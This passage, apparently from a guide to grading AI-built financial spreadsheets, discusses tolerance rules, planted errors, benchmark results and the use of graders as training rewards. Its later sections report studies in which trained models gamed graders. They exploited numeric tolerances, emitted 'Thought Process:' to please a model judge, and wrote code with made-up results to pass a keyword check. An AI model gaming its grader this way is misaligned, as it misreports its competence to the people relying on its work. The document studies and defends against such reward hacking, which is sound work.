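| Largest cost 200.6 instead of 200 | 3.476 | None, but the mistake is real | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Net debt 280.5 instead of 276 | 3.506 | False breach | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
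| Largest cost 201.2 instead of 200 | 3.503 | False breach | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Exact match and the 0.5% rule both fail the correct workbook. The 2% rule passes one workbook with a false breach, and the 5% rule passes two. The materiality-based rule gives a result that suits the lender in all four cases, but hand-picked examples are weak evidence. A uniform 1% rule would also pass the first version and fail the last two. It would differ from the materiality-based rule only by failing the second version, which some designers would want to fail anyway because it contains a real mistake.

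### Collecting correct workbooks

The correct workbooks in the test should differ from the reference for legitimate reasons. If they are all copies of the reference, every rule passes them, and the test can't show any benefit from a wide tolerance. The designer should therefore have several experts complete each task without seeing the reference. Some of the correct workbooks should be AI-built ones that experts accept, because the grader will be used on AI-built workbooks.

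A designer can't assume that a workbook is correct because a professional built it, so someone has to check it. *FinSpread-Bench* (Klees and Eber, 2026) tested how well AI systems copy figures from borrowers' accounts into a lender's standard format, a task that also requires some calculation. Human underwriters matched the expected value in about 89% of the fields, though this figure may be too low because Klees and Eber work for a company that sells such automation. The underwriters applied ambiguous guidelines inconsistently, ignored notes in the accounts and made typing errors. The test had 1,312 fields across 84 documents, or about 16 per document. If mistakes were independent, a person who gets 89% of fields right would complete only about 16% of documents without a mistake.

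Two reviewers should examine each workbook separately and accept it only if they would let the model user rely on it. They shouldn't see the reference values, because comparing numbers with an answer key is the grader's job. If a reviewer finds a mistake, the workbook can move to the faulty set, where real mistakes are more useful than planted ones.

Some tests include no correct work. In *AUDITFLOW*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 1,000 known inconsistencies in company filings and noted that this doesn't measure false alarms on compliant filings. The system recognized 90.6% to 94.8% of the cases as violations, depending on the AI model, but a program that called every number wrong would have scored 100%.

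### Planting errors

The designer records the type, size and location of each seeded error, and should include errors in formulas as well as in numbers. Tracelight planted 480 errors in 80 Excel models to test how well AI systems review workbooks. The errors included broken links, off-by-one ranges, references to the wrong line, typed numbers in place of formulas, and reversed signs. Tracelight's own product found 68% of them, compared with 37% for Opus 4.8 and 31% for GPT-5.5. Tracelight designed the test and sells the product that scored highest, but its list of errors is a reasonable place to start.

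The designer should size planted errors relative to the user's limit, because the rules are likely to disagree near it. For the lender, the designer could plant cost errors that lower EBITDA by 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.3, 2.3 and 4.6. The debt ratio then ranges from 3.46 to 3.66, crossing the limit of 3.50 between the third error and the fourth. If every planted error were as large as 4.6, pre-tax income would be 11.5% too low and the workbook would always fail, so a 5% tolerance would look safe.

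A designer can't directly set how much a formula error changes a workbook's outputs, so the program has to plant the error, recalculate, and record the change in each key output. If none of them changes, no numeric tolerance will catch the error. These errors should be counted separately so they don't add the same number of false passes to every rule.

The designer should plant errors in both inputs and final results, because only input errors spread to other cells. The errors should also fall in cells with values of different sizes. Some workbooks should get two or three errors that are each too small to matter alone, because performance materiality is meant to catch that case.

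The planted number also has to look like the numbers around it. If every cost in a workbook is in whole millions and the planted one is 201.37, a model judge could find the error from its decimals without checking any arithmetic.

### Asking model users which errors matter

An error's size alone can't show whether it is harmful. If the test's designer labels an error harmful whenever it moves the debt ratio across 3.50, and derives the materiality-based tolerance from the same threshold, the test will favor that tolerance because the labels share its assumption. The labels need to come from people who haven't seen the tolerances.

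A direct way to test whether an error is harmful is to show lenders a workbook's outputs and ask what they would do. Some lenders see the correct version and others see the faulty one, without knowing which they have. If the faulty version leads to different decisions, the error is harmful. This test could also show that the limit is in the wrong place. For example, some lenders might telephone the borrower over a ratio of 3.503, and others might start to worry at 3.48.

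Telling people about an error and asking whether it matters takes less work, but it encourages them to say yes. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) describes a small check of this kind, in which AI agents tried to reproduce tables from social science papers. People reviewed 53 differences between the published and reproduced results and confirmed 49 as meaningful. Where two people reviewed the same difference, they agreed in all 27 cases that it was meaningful, but in only 13 about where it came from. The agreement is encouraging, but because almost all the differences were meaningful, the check provides little evidence of whether people can recognize a harmless one. The designer should include differences that come only from rounding and see how many people call them harmful.

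Several users should judge each error, and the designer should decide beforehand how many have to agree. With five lenders, an error might count as harmful if at least four change their decision and harmless if at most one does. The results should show the rest separately as contested.

The test workbooks fall into three groups: correct ones, ones with harmful errors, and ones with real but harmless errors. A false failure is a correct workbook that fails, and a false pass is a workbook with harmful errors that passes. Whether the third group should pass depends on the benchmark's purpose, so the designer should report its results separately.

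### Grading and plotting the results

Every tolerance rule should grade the same workbooks, prepared the same way, and combine cell results into a grade by the same method. If one grader converts units first and another doesn't, the comparison measures the effect of unit conversion. A materiality-based rule that checks only key outputs will fail fewer correct workbooks than an exact match on 594 cells, but much of that difference comes from checking fewer cells. The designer can separate the two effects by running the comparison once on all cells and once on key outputs only.

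To compare the two rules fairly, the designer should use about half of the tasks to find the best uniform percentage and correct obvious mistakes in the materiality-based rule, then keep both rules unchanged while grading the other half. Two versions of materiality are worth testing, one that takes 5% of pre-tax income and one that starts from the user's decision, since the second could succeed where the first fails.

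The counts in the next table are invented. Suppose the second half contains 200 correct workbooks and 200 with a harmful error.

| Rule | Correct workbooks failed | Harmful workbooks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 88 (44%) | 4 (2%) |
| Uniform 0.5% | 48 (24%) | 16 (8%) |
| Uniform 2% | 20 (10%) | 44 (22%) |
| Uniform 5% | 12 (6%) | 84 (42%) |
| Materiality-based | 16 (8%) | 20 (10%) |

On a graph with false failures on the horizontal axis and false passes on the vertical axis, the uniform rules form a curve that falls from left to right. A perfect rule would be at the bottom left corner. The materiality-based rule improves on the uniform rules if its point lies below the curve.

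The materiality-based rule fails about 8% of correct workbooks and passes 10% of harmful ones. Linear interpolation between the results at 2% and 5% suggests that a uniform tolerance with the same failure rate on correct workbooks would pass about 32% of harmful ones. Halving and doubling all the materiality-based tolerances would give a second curve to compare with the uniform one. If the curves cross, each method is better in a different range.

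Compared with the uniform 0.5% rule, the materiality-based rule fails fewer correct workbooks (8 per hundred instead of 24) but passes slightly more harmful ones (10 per hundred instead of 8). If correct and harmful workbooks are equally common, the 0.5% rule prevents two false passes for every 16 false failures it adds. Someone who considers a false pass more than eight times as bad as a false failure should therefore choose the 0.5% rule.

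### How many workbooks the test needs

Chance can strongly affect the results of small tests. The next table gives a 95% confidence interval for each invented false-pass rate, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest method when a rate is close to zero.

| Rule | False passes | Interval with 50 workbooks | Interval with 200 workbooks |
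|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 2% | 0–10% | 1–5% |
| Uniform 0.5% | 8% | 3–19% | 5–13% |
| Uniform 2% | 22% | 13–35% | 17–28% |
| Uniform 5% | 42% | 29–56% | 35–49% |
| Materiality-based | 10% | 4–21% | 7–15% |

With 50 harmful workbooks, the intervals for the materiality-based rule and the 2% rule overlap. With 200, they don't.

However, comparing intervals wastes information because both rules grade the same workbooks. It is better to look only at the workbooks where the rules disagree. Suppose that among 50 harmful workbooks, the 2% rule alone passes seven and the materiality-based rule alone passes one. If the rules were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. With 200 harmful workbooks and a split of 28 to 4, the probability is about 1 in 50,000.

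A rule that fails none of 50 correct workbooks could still wrongly fail as many as 7% of correct workbooks in general. With no failures in 200, that upper limit drops to 1.9%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 380 correct workbooks with no failures.

These figures all assume that the workbooks are independent, which faulty copies of the same model are not. If the designer makes 200 faulty workbooks by planting ten different errors in each of 20 models, and results within a model have a correlation of 0.2, the test provides about as much information as 200/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or 71, independent workbooks. It is better to use many models and plant few errors in each.

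### A published test with planted errors

The closest published experiment varies the tolerance of a program that checks company accounts. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) took annual accounts from 43 large American companies and made copies with one error each, for a total of 1,985 sets of accounts. Most errors changed a number by 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. Some made items disagree with their total, and others broke a link between statements, such as the match between net income in the income statement and the cash flow statement.

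The checker tests 15 relationships that should hold in any of these accounts, such as assets equaling liabilities plus equity. It raises an alarm when the two sides differ by more than a set percentage.

| Threshold | Planted errors caught | False alarms on 43 clean sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 52.8% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 52.5% | 0 |
| 1% | 38.6% | 0 |
| 5% | 21.5% | 0 |
| 10% | 13.0% | 0 |
| 20% | 3.7% | 0 |

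Loosening the tolerance from 0.01% to 5% makes the checker miss about three in five of the errors it could otherwise catch. Loosening it only to 0.1% makes it miss almost none of them, which makes sense because the smallest planted error is 0.5%.

The shape of this decline comes largely from the sizes of the errors that Panda planted. At the strictest setting, the checker catches about half of the errors (52.8%), whatever their size. With six sizes in roughly equal numbers, a 5% threshold should retain the catches at 10% and 20%, and perhaps some at exactly 5%. That would be two-sixths to three-sixths of 52.8%, or 18% to 26%, and the actual figure is 21.5%. If all the errors had been 20%, the same threshold would have barely reduced the catch rate. This is another reason for a designer to choose error sizes around the user's limit.

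Even the strictest setting missed 47% of the errors, because they didn't affect any of the 15 relationships the checker tested. It found every error that broke a link between statements, but only 31% of the arithmetic errors and 14% of the inconsistencies between years. Panda then extended the checker to 30 relationships. This version caught every error but also flagged every clean set, because some of the added relationships depend on line items that the test accounts leave out. One of them compared spending on equipment with all cash used for investing, and the two could differ by more than 1,000%. No sensible tolerance would have fixed that, so the choice of relationships mattered more than the size of the tolerance.

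The absence of false alarms provides little evidence about tolerances. Panda kept only accounts that passed basic consistency checks and calculated some missing figures to fit exactly, so the 15 relationships hold by construction in the clean data. The experiment could therefore measure how many errors a wider tolerance misses, but not how many false alarms it prevents. With only 43 clean sets, the result is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 8.2%.

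FinVerBench's checker also compares numbers within one set of accounts, while a spreadsheet grader compares each cell with a reference. A grader would catch a wrong cost line even if the error broke none of the 15 relationships, so the 52.8% doesn't predict how many errors a grader would catch. Panda also didn't ask anyone which errors would change a decision. An undetected error of 0.5% might be harmless, so an error the checker misses isn't necessarily a false pass. The paper is a single-author preprint, and other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

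### What rounding did to the planted errors

Panda also gave 105 of the sets, 43 clean and 62 faulty, to language models. Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors without a false alarm. But some of the planted numbers had decimals in accounts that otherwise used whole millions, and the model's explanations sometimes mentioned the decimals. For example, an error of 0.5% turned $532 million into $534.66 million.

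When Panda rounded the planted numbers like the rest of the accounts, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 79% of the errors, still without a false alarm. Qwen 3 235B's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%. The effect of rounding therefore depends on the model, and a designer who tests a model judge on unrounded errors could considerably overestimate how many errors it catches.

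Rounding can also make an error impossible to identify. In accounts rounded to whole millions, a 0.5% error on a line of $100 million is $0.5 million, or half the rounding unit, so a reader can't tell it from rounding. A spreadsheet grader has the same problem with any planted error smaller than the cell's noise floor, so the designer shouldn't count a failure to catch one as a false pass.

Most of the other models often called clean accounts faulty. Nine of the 14 complete runs flagged at least 95% of the clean sets, and seven of those flagged all of them. GPT-4.1 flagged 41 of the 43. In 39 of those cases its arithmetic was right but the gap it found wasn't an error, usually because the accounts left out some line items. For Cisco, it added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then objected that this didn't match the $35.0 billion reported for total current assets. The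 rest was in assets that the accounts didn't list separately.

The instructions may have encouraged this, because they gave the models a list of simplified relationships to check, so Panda doesn't claim that the models would behave the same way with other instructions. Still, a model judge that flags everything as wrong would catch every seeded error, and only tests on correct workbooks would reveal its false alarms.

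### Scores under strict and loose tolerances

A few benchmarks report how the same answers score under different tolerances. The clearest example is *TaxCalcBench*, by Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025), who work for a tax software company. They gave AI models the data for 51 invented US tax returns and compared the most important lines of each completed return with the correct values. A return passes the strict test if all of those lines match and the lenient test if each is within $5. The table shows results for each model's best setting, with four attempts at every return.

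| Model | Strict | Within $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 38% |

Newer AI models would probably do better, but the gap between the columns is still informative. A $5 tolerance raised the share of correct returns by 15 to 20 percentage points but the share of correct lines by only 4 or 5, because without it, one line that is off by a few dollars is enough to fail a whole return.

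Much of the gap arises because the models often applied the tax rates directly instead of looking up the tax in a table. The official instructions require taxpayers to use the table for taxable income below $100,000, and it gives one amount for each $50 band of income. In one return with taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 calculated 10% of $16,550 plus 12% of $9,450, or $2,789, but the table gives $2,792.

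The table's amount appears to be the tax on the middle of the band, $26,025, since 12% of the extra $25 is $3. At a 12% rate, the shortcut can be wrong by no more than about $3, so it always passes with a $5 tolerance. At 22%, the highest rate within the table, it can be wrong by up to $5.50, so it would occasionally fail when the income is near an edge of its band.

The $5 tolerance also accepts differences that may come from rounding. Claude Sonnet 4 reported taxable benefits of $1,690 where the reference had $1,689, and Bock and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous rounding rules occasionally allow more than one answer. A tolerance of $1 would accept that answer and reject the $2,789. A taxpayer would hardly notice the $3, but the instructions specify the method, and Bock and colleagues treat the strict score as the only one that matters for a real return.

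The choice of tolerance can also change how models compare. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a small thinking budget and Claude Sonnet 4 with its smallest thinking budget each got 10.3% of returns right on the strict test. On the lenient test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 19.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.3%.

### Credit that falls as the error grows

A designer can combine several tolerances instead of choosing one. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) describes such a score for OfficeQA, a set of questions about old US Treasury reports. The score compares each answer with the reference at tolerances of 0%, 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%. A match at tolerance t has a weight of 1/(1 + 20t), so the weights are 1, 0.83, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.33. The score is the sum of the weights for the tolerances the answer meets, divided by 3.33, the sum of all five weights.

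| Error | Tolerances met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | All five | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 10% | 0.70 |
| 2% | 2.5%, 5%, 10% | 0.45 |
| 4% | 5%, 10% | 0.25 |
| 8% | 10% | 0.10 |

This scoring removes the abrupt change from pass to fail at a single percentage, but it still treats every number alike. A debt ratio of 3.52 instead of 3.45 is about 2% too high and earns 0.45, although it shows the lender a false breach. A ratio of 3.38 is about 2% too low and shows no breach, but it earns the same. The score also falls fastest for the smallest differences, which are the most likely to be harmless. An EBITDA of 79.9 instead of 80 loses 30% of the credit, although rounding could explain the difference.

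*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a set of 133 questions on the same reports, requires answers to be strictly correct, and the AI agents tested on it averaged 34.1%. A strict rule is useful for these questions because the Treasury often revised its statistics in later months and years. An agent that took a figure from the wrong edition could be off by less than 1%, and a 1% tolerance would accept that answer.

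*From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* also appears to grade the cells of SpreadsheetBench 2 with a tolerance of 1%, or an absolute tolerance of 0.01 if either of the numbers being compared is zero. The benchmark requires an exact match, so scores under the two rules aren't comparable.

For the small company, a 1% tolerance would be a fairly good choice. It allows the debt ratio to reach 3.485, which is still within the loan's limit, and the terminal value to be off by 4.3, half the error the buyer could accept. It would still fail some correct work, because differently rounded inputs can move the terminal value by 1.6%. The allowance for zeros is also risky for rates. If the correct growth rate is 0 and the AI enters 0.9%, stored as 0.009, the rate passes, even though the terminal value rises from 333 to 370.

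## Using the tolerances as a training reward

A test on a fixed set of workbooks shows how often a tolerance fails good work or passes bad work. When developers use the grader to train an AI, however, the workbooks change as the AI learns. In reinforcement learning, the AI attempts the same task several times and the grader gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training makes the kinds of attempt that earned higher rewards more common, so a tolerance that lets an error through also affects how often the AI makes that error later.

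### The expected reward

Let p be the true success rate, the share of attempts that a competent user would accept. Let f be the share of correct attempts that the grader fails and g the share of wrong attempts that it passes. The average reward is then

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g = g + (1 − f − g)p.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relationship. The slope, 1 − f − g, is the difference in average reward between a correct attempt and a wrong one. The table compares a strict grader with a loose one.

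| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| False failures, f | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| False passes, g | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Slope, 1 − f − g | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Average reward at 20% success | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Average reward at 80% success | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The loose grader gives more reward at both success rates, but this doesn't help the AI learn, because training compares attempts at the same task with each other. Learning depends on how much the reward rises with the success rate, and it rises more under the strict grader, even though at a success rate of 80% the strict grader misgrades about 16% of attempts and the loose one misgrades 9%.

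Many training methods also divide the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap between correct and wrong attempts then becomes (1 − f − g)/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the average reward. For the two graders, this gives:

| True success rate | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.2 |

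The strict grader gives a much stronger signal while the AI rarely succeeds. Once the AI nearly always succeeds, the loose grader does better, because the main source of noise is then correct work that a grader marks wrong.

### Experiments with random grading errors

Rad and colleagues trained a small language model on about 10,000 programming problems and flipped some of the grades at random. With accurate grades, the model solved 20.8% of new problems on the first try, up from about 13% before training. They then tried two graders with a slope of 0.3. The model scored 16.0% with the grader that made only false failures and 14.6% with the one that made only false passes. This fits the formula, which gives the first grader about twice the signal of the second at a success rate of 15% (1.45 against 0.69). When the slope was slightly negative, the score fell to almost zero.

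Moderate rates of random grading error often do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), random errors in up to 20% of grades lowered the score on a programming test by less than one percentage point, and errors in 30% lowered it by about two points. Those errors affected all the attempts at a task together, whereas Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which flipping only 10% of individual grades lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

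False failures sometimes do more harm than false passes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using graders with different faults. The table shows the percentage of new problems that each model answered exactly after training.

| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
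| Accurate | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Passes answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes answers less than 100% off | 66.9 | 50.8 |

Random false failures lowered OLMo3's performance by 13.5 points, more than twice as much as random false passes did. The formula partly explains this, since it favors a grader with false passes once most answers are correct. But Qwen3 also ended with a high success rate, and false passes lowered its performance slightly more than false failures did.

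The false failures of real graders are rarely random. Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of the answers a mathematics grader had rejected were correct, mostly because of differences in language, format or notation. Early in training, the grader rejected every attempt at about half of the problems, although only about 35% of the problems had no correct attempt. The AI can't learn anything from a problem if every attempt at it gets 0.

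Adding a small language model to recheck rejected answers raised average scores on four mathematics tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for one AI model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another, and made training only about 6% more expensive. Most of the first model's gain came from a test made up of questions whose answers are hard to check.

A spreadsheet grader can cause the same loss. If the expert rounded an input and the tolerance is too tight, every correct attempt at that task fails. The AI might also learn to copy the expert's rounding, which would make its workbooks less accurate. In one of Egashira and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese because the grader failed every answer in English. A grader could adapt Xu and colleagues' remedy by rechecking failed workbooks for differences in units, signs and layout, so that the numeric tolerance can stay narrow.

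### When training raises the false-pass rate

The expected-reward formula treats g as fixed, but the AI can raise it by finding wrong answers that pass. If g rises by 0.10, the average reward rises by 0.10(1 − p). With the loose grader and a success rate of 20%, that is 0.08, as much as the AI would gain by raising its true success rate by 11 points. At a success rate of 90%, the same increase in g is equivalent to only 1.4 points, so the AI gains most from exploiting a tolerance on tasks it finds hard.

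As g rises, the slope shrinks. For the loose grader, it reaches zero when g is 0.95, and the grader then rewards wrong work as much as correct work. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) therefore lets the probability of a false pass change throughout training, though it assumes that the grader never fails correct work.

By about step 50 of 500 in Egashira and colleagues' training runs with a 10% tolerance, almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass, even though the instructions never mentioned the tolerance. Nearly all attempts then earned the same reward, so the models could learn little from further training. Both models still improved on their starting scores but ended far below the scores they reached with an accurate grader. The researchers saw the same pattern in repeated runs and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

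A much smaller tolerance did not solve the problem for a model that already followed instructions well. Its training stalled at a tolerance of 0.01%, and its accuracy fell during training at every larger tolerance tested. The paper suggests that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them provided little signal for improvement.

A tolerance can also do more harm if it favors one direction. When Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range and put it entirely above or below the correct answer, results were worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo3. They think a one-sided range teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate. The small company's role-based rule lets EBITDA be 1.5 too high but only 1.14 too low. This asymmetry is much milder, but using 1.14 in both directions would be safer in training.

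### Which false passes an AI learns to use

Some false passes matter less because the AI doesn't learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies programming tests that accept the same wrong program every time. It cites an audit of two public sets of programming tasks, where the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Gupta and Joshi report that training on such tests inflated the reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and that false passes did not become more common over 800 training steps.

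A numeric tolerance is probably easier to exploit, because an AI that is learning to calculate produces nearly correct answers anyway. The number of tasks that share the same gap in grading may also matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gave each of 64 tasks one wrong answer that passed, and varied how many tasks shared the same one. The initial false-pass rate stayed constant, but sharing suppressed exploitation in some cases and amplified it in others. A uniform 5% tolerance leaves the same gap in every cell, so the same habit of rough calculation could be rewarded in every cell.

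Gupta and Joshi describe a gap in one mathematics grader, which accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference value is 10,000 or more. This would matter in spreadsheets because Excel stores dates as day counts. The counts for present-day dates are well above 10,000, so the grader would accept a date that is a day late.

Replacing the numeric check with a language model brings other risks. In one experiment in the survey, the judge passed answers that opened with a phrase suggesting careful reasoning, and the AI it was grading came to output just "Thought Process:" about 94% of the time. A numeric tolerance at least requires an answer close to the right one, which may be why Egashira and colleagues' models stalled instead of failing completely. When the grader instead passed any answer containing the word "python", Qwen3 learned to write code with made-up results and got fewer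 than 1% of the problems right.

None of these experiments used spreadsheets, and most of the research uses small models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained an AI, 44 used a Qwen model. Egashira and colleagues also counted every inexact answer as wrong, while a materiality-based tolerance deliberately accepts errors that don't change the user's decision. But training can turn an occasional small error into a habit. If EBITDA passes whenever it is within 1.14 of the correct value, nothing discourages the AI from always leaving out a cost of 1.0, and the same omission could be harmful in another company's workbook.

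### Deliberate errors below the threshold

Companies have also exploited tolerances. In 1998 Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, complained that some companies deliberately recorded errors below a certain percentage and defended them as immaterial. The SEC press release *Commission Staff Issues Accounting Bulletin Addressing the Concept of Materiality* (1999) describes the use of "immaterial" adjustments to manage reported earnings as a growing practice.

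Suppose the small company's managers get a bonus if pre-tax income reaches 41.5. The true figure is 40, and overall materiality is 2.0. The managers understate expenses by 1.6, report income of 41.6 and get the bonus. An auditor who looked only at the size of the error would let it stand because it is below materiality.

The SEC staff responded with Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, which lists circumstances that can make a small error material. It also tells managers not to make intentional errors to manage earnings, even if the amounts are immaterial, because such errors may break the law requiring companies to keep accurate books. Intent alone doesn't make an error material under the bulletin, but it can be significant evidence that the error is.

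Training resembles this practice because an AI that receives the same reward for any error below a limit has no reason to avoid those errors. But the bulletin's rule depends on intent, which a cell check can't detect. If EBITDA is 79 instead of 80, the AI may have misread a document, rounded too early or learned a shortcut that usually passes, and the check gives the same result in all three cases. Training also makes whatever passes more common, even if the AI doesn't intend to exploit the limit.

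An auditor can question managers and read their emails, and managers can face legal penalties. The designer of a training reward has to look for a pattern across many workbooks instead, as auditors do when they check whether a company's estimates all lean the same way. The designer can also remove the incentive directly by changing the reward.

### Pass/fail or a reward that falls with the error

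Many developers use pass/fail rewards, which Cai and colleagues describe as a way to reduce exploitation of the grader. But a pass/fail reward gives the AI no reason to improve an answer that is already within the tolerance. A designer could instead give full reward for any error within the noise floor and reduce it steadily to zero at the user's limit. For EBITDA, with a noise floor of 0.25 and a limit of 1.14, an error of 0.7 would earn

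(1.14 − 0.7)/(1.14 − 0.25) = 0.49.

Whether this helps depends on which methods the AI can choose from. Suppose a quick method always gets EBITDA wrong by 0.7, while a careful method gets it exactly right 40% of the time and is far off otherwise.

| Reward rule | Quick method | Careful method |
|---|---|---|
| Pass within 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Falls from 0.25 to 1.14 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Pass within 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |

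The falling reward narrows the quick method's advantage but doesn't remove it until the careful method succeeds at least 49% of the time. Squaring the reward would cut the quick method's score to 0.24, and the careful method would score higher immediately. A strict pass/fail rule also favors the careful method, but an AI that never gets within 0.25 would learn nothing from that rule.

A falling reward causes another problem when the training method divides by the standard deviation. If three attempts earn 1.00 and a fourth earns 0.98, the division gives the fourth attempt the same penalty as if it had earned 0. The reward should therefore be flat within the noise floor, or training will punish harmless rounding. The designer could also use a training method without this division.

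### Whether to disclose the tolerance

Withholding the tolerance offers little protection during training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that an AI can find gaps in a grader from repeated rewards, without seeing the grader's code. Egashira and colleagues' models found the 10% tolerance this way. Withholding the tolerance works better for a final test that gives the AI no feedback.

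Telling the AI the tolerances can prevent some false failures. If the instructions say that the lender needs a debt ratio accurate to 0.01, the AI can avoid rounding it to one decimal. But a capable AI can then aim for the edge of the tolerance from its first attempt. A designer can get most of the benefit by stating the rounding rule, the units and the workbook's purpose without giving the exact tolerance for each cell.

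The grader could instead pick EBITDA's tolerance at random between 0.25 and 1.14 for each attempt. An error of 0.7 would then pass 49% of the time, so its average reward would be the same as under the falling rule. Egashira and colleagues got better results when their grader passed nearly correct answers only some of the time. However, two identical workbooks could get different grades, which would be hard to defend in a published benchmark.

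### Changing inputs during training

In training, an AI can learn shortcuts because they give an acceptable number for the original inputs. Changing the inputs and recalculating catches these shortcuts, just as it exposes wrong formulas. Suppose the AI leaves out a sales commission of 0.25% of revenue. With revenue of 400, EBITDA is 1.0 too high, which is within the tolerance of 1.14, so the workbook passes. If the grader doubles revenue, the error grows to 2.0 and the workbook fails.

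Gupta and Joshi describe a similar safeguard for a set of logic tasks. The original grader checked only the final labels, so trained AIs listed labels instead of working out the rule behind them. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A grader that also tested answers on altered versions of each task kept the reward close to true performance.

Each changed input means another recalculation for every attempt, and training can involve many thousands of attempts. If the grader always changes revenue, the AI may learn to handle revenue correctly and neglect everything else, so the grader should vary which inputs it changes and by how much. Even then, the test won't catch a constant error that stays within the tolerance, such as a fixed cost that is always 1.0 too low.

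### A stricter grade kept out of training

The designer can detect that kind of error by grading a sample of workbooks with a much narrower tolerance and keeping the result out of the reward. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* uses a similar comparison, counting the answers that a faulty grader accepts and a strict one rejects.

Suppose that before training, 500 of 1,000 workbooks pass the normal grade and 450 pass the strict one. After training, 900 pass the normal grade and 600 pass the strict one. Passes have risen by 400 under the normal grade but by only 150 under the strict grade. The number of workbooks that pass only the normal grade has therefore risen from 50 to 300, which suggests that the AI has learned to use the tolerance. Some of the original 50 may have been correct work that the strict grade wrongly failed, so the increase in this count is more informative than the count itself.

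The designer should also plot the size of the errors. If many fall just inside the limit, the AI has probably learned where the limit is. But an even spread doesn't show that the tolerance is harmless, because a pass/fail reward is the same for every error within the tolerance. Errors that are mostly too high or mostly too low are another warning sign.

A strict grade requires precise reference values, and an expert may have to review the workbooks on which the two grades disagree. The developer also has to keep the strict grade out of training decisions. If the developer runs training 20 times and keeps the AI with the best strict score, the strict grade becomes a training target too, although a weaker one than the reward.

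Some developers may prefer to use an accurate grade in the reward itself. Egashira and colleagues used an accurate grade at every tenth training step. This mostly prevented training from stalling, but the AI still learned to trigger false passes on the other steps. When training had collapsed completely, they needed the accurate grade at every second step.

For spreadsheets, the designer can often avoid this compromise by training on tasks that supply unrounded inputs and permit only one method. Correct work on such tasks rarely falls outside even a very narrow tolerance. The designer can use the wider, materiality-based tolerance in a separate test of whether the lender could use the finished workbook.
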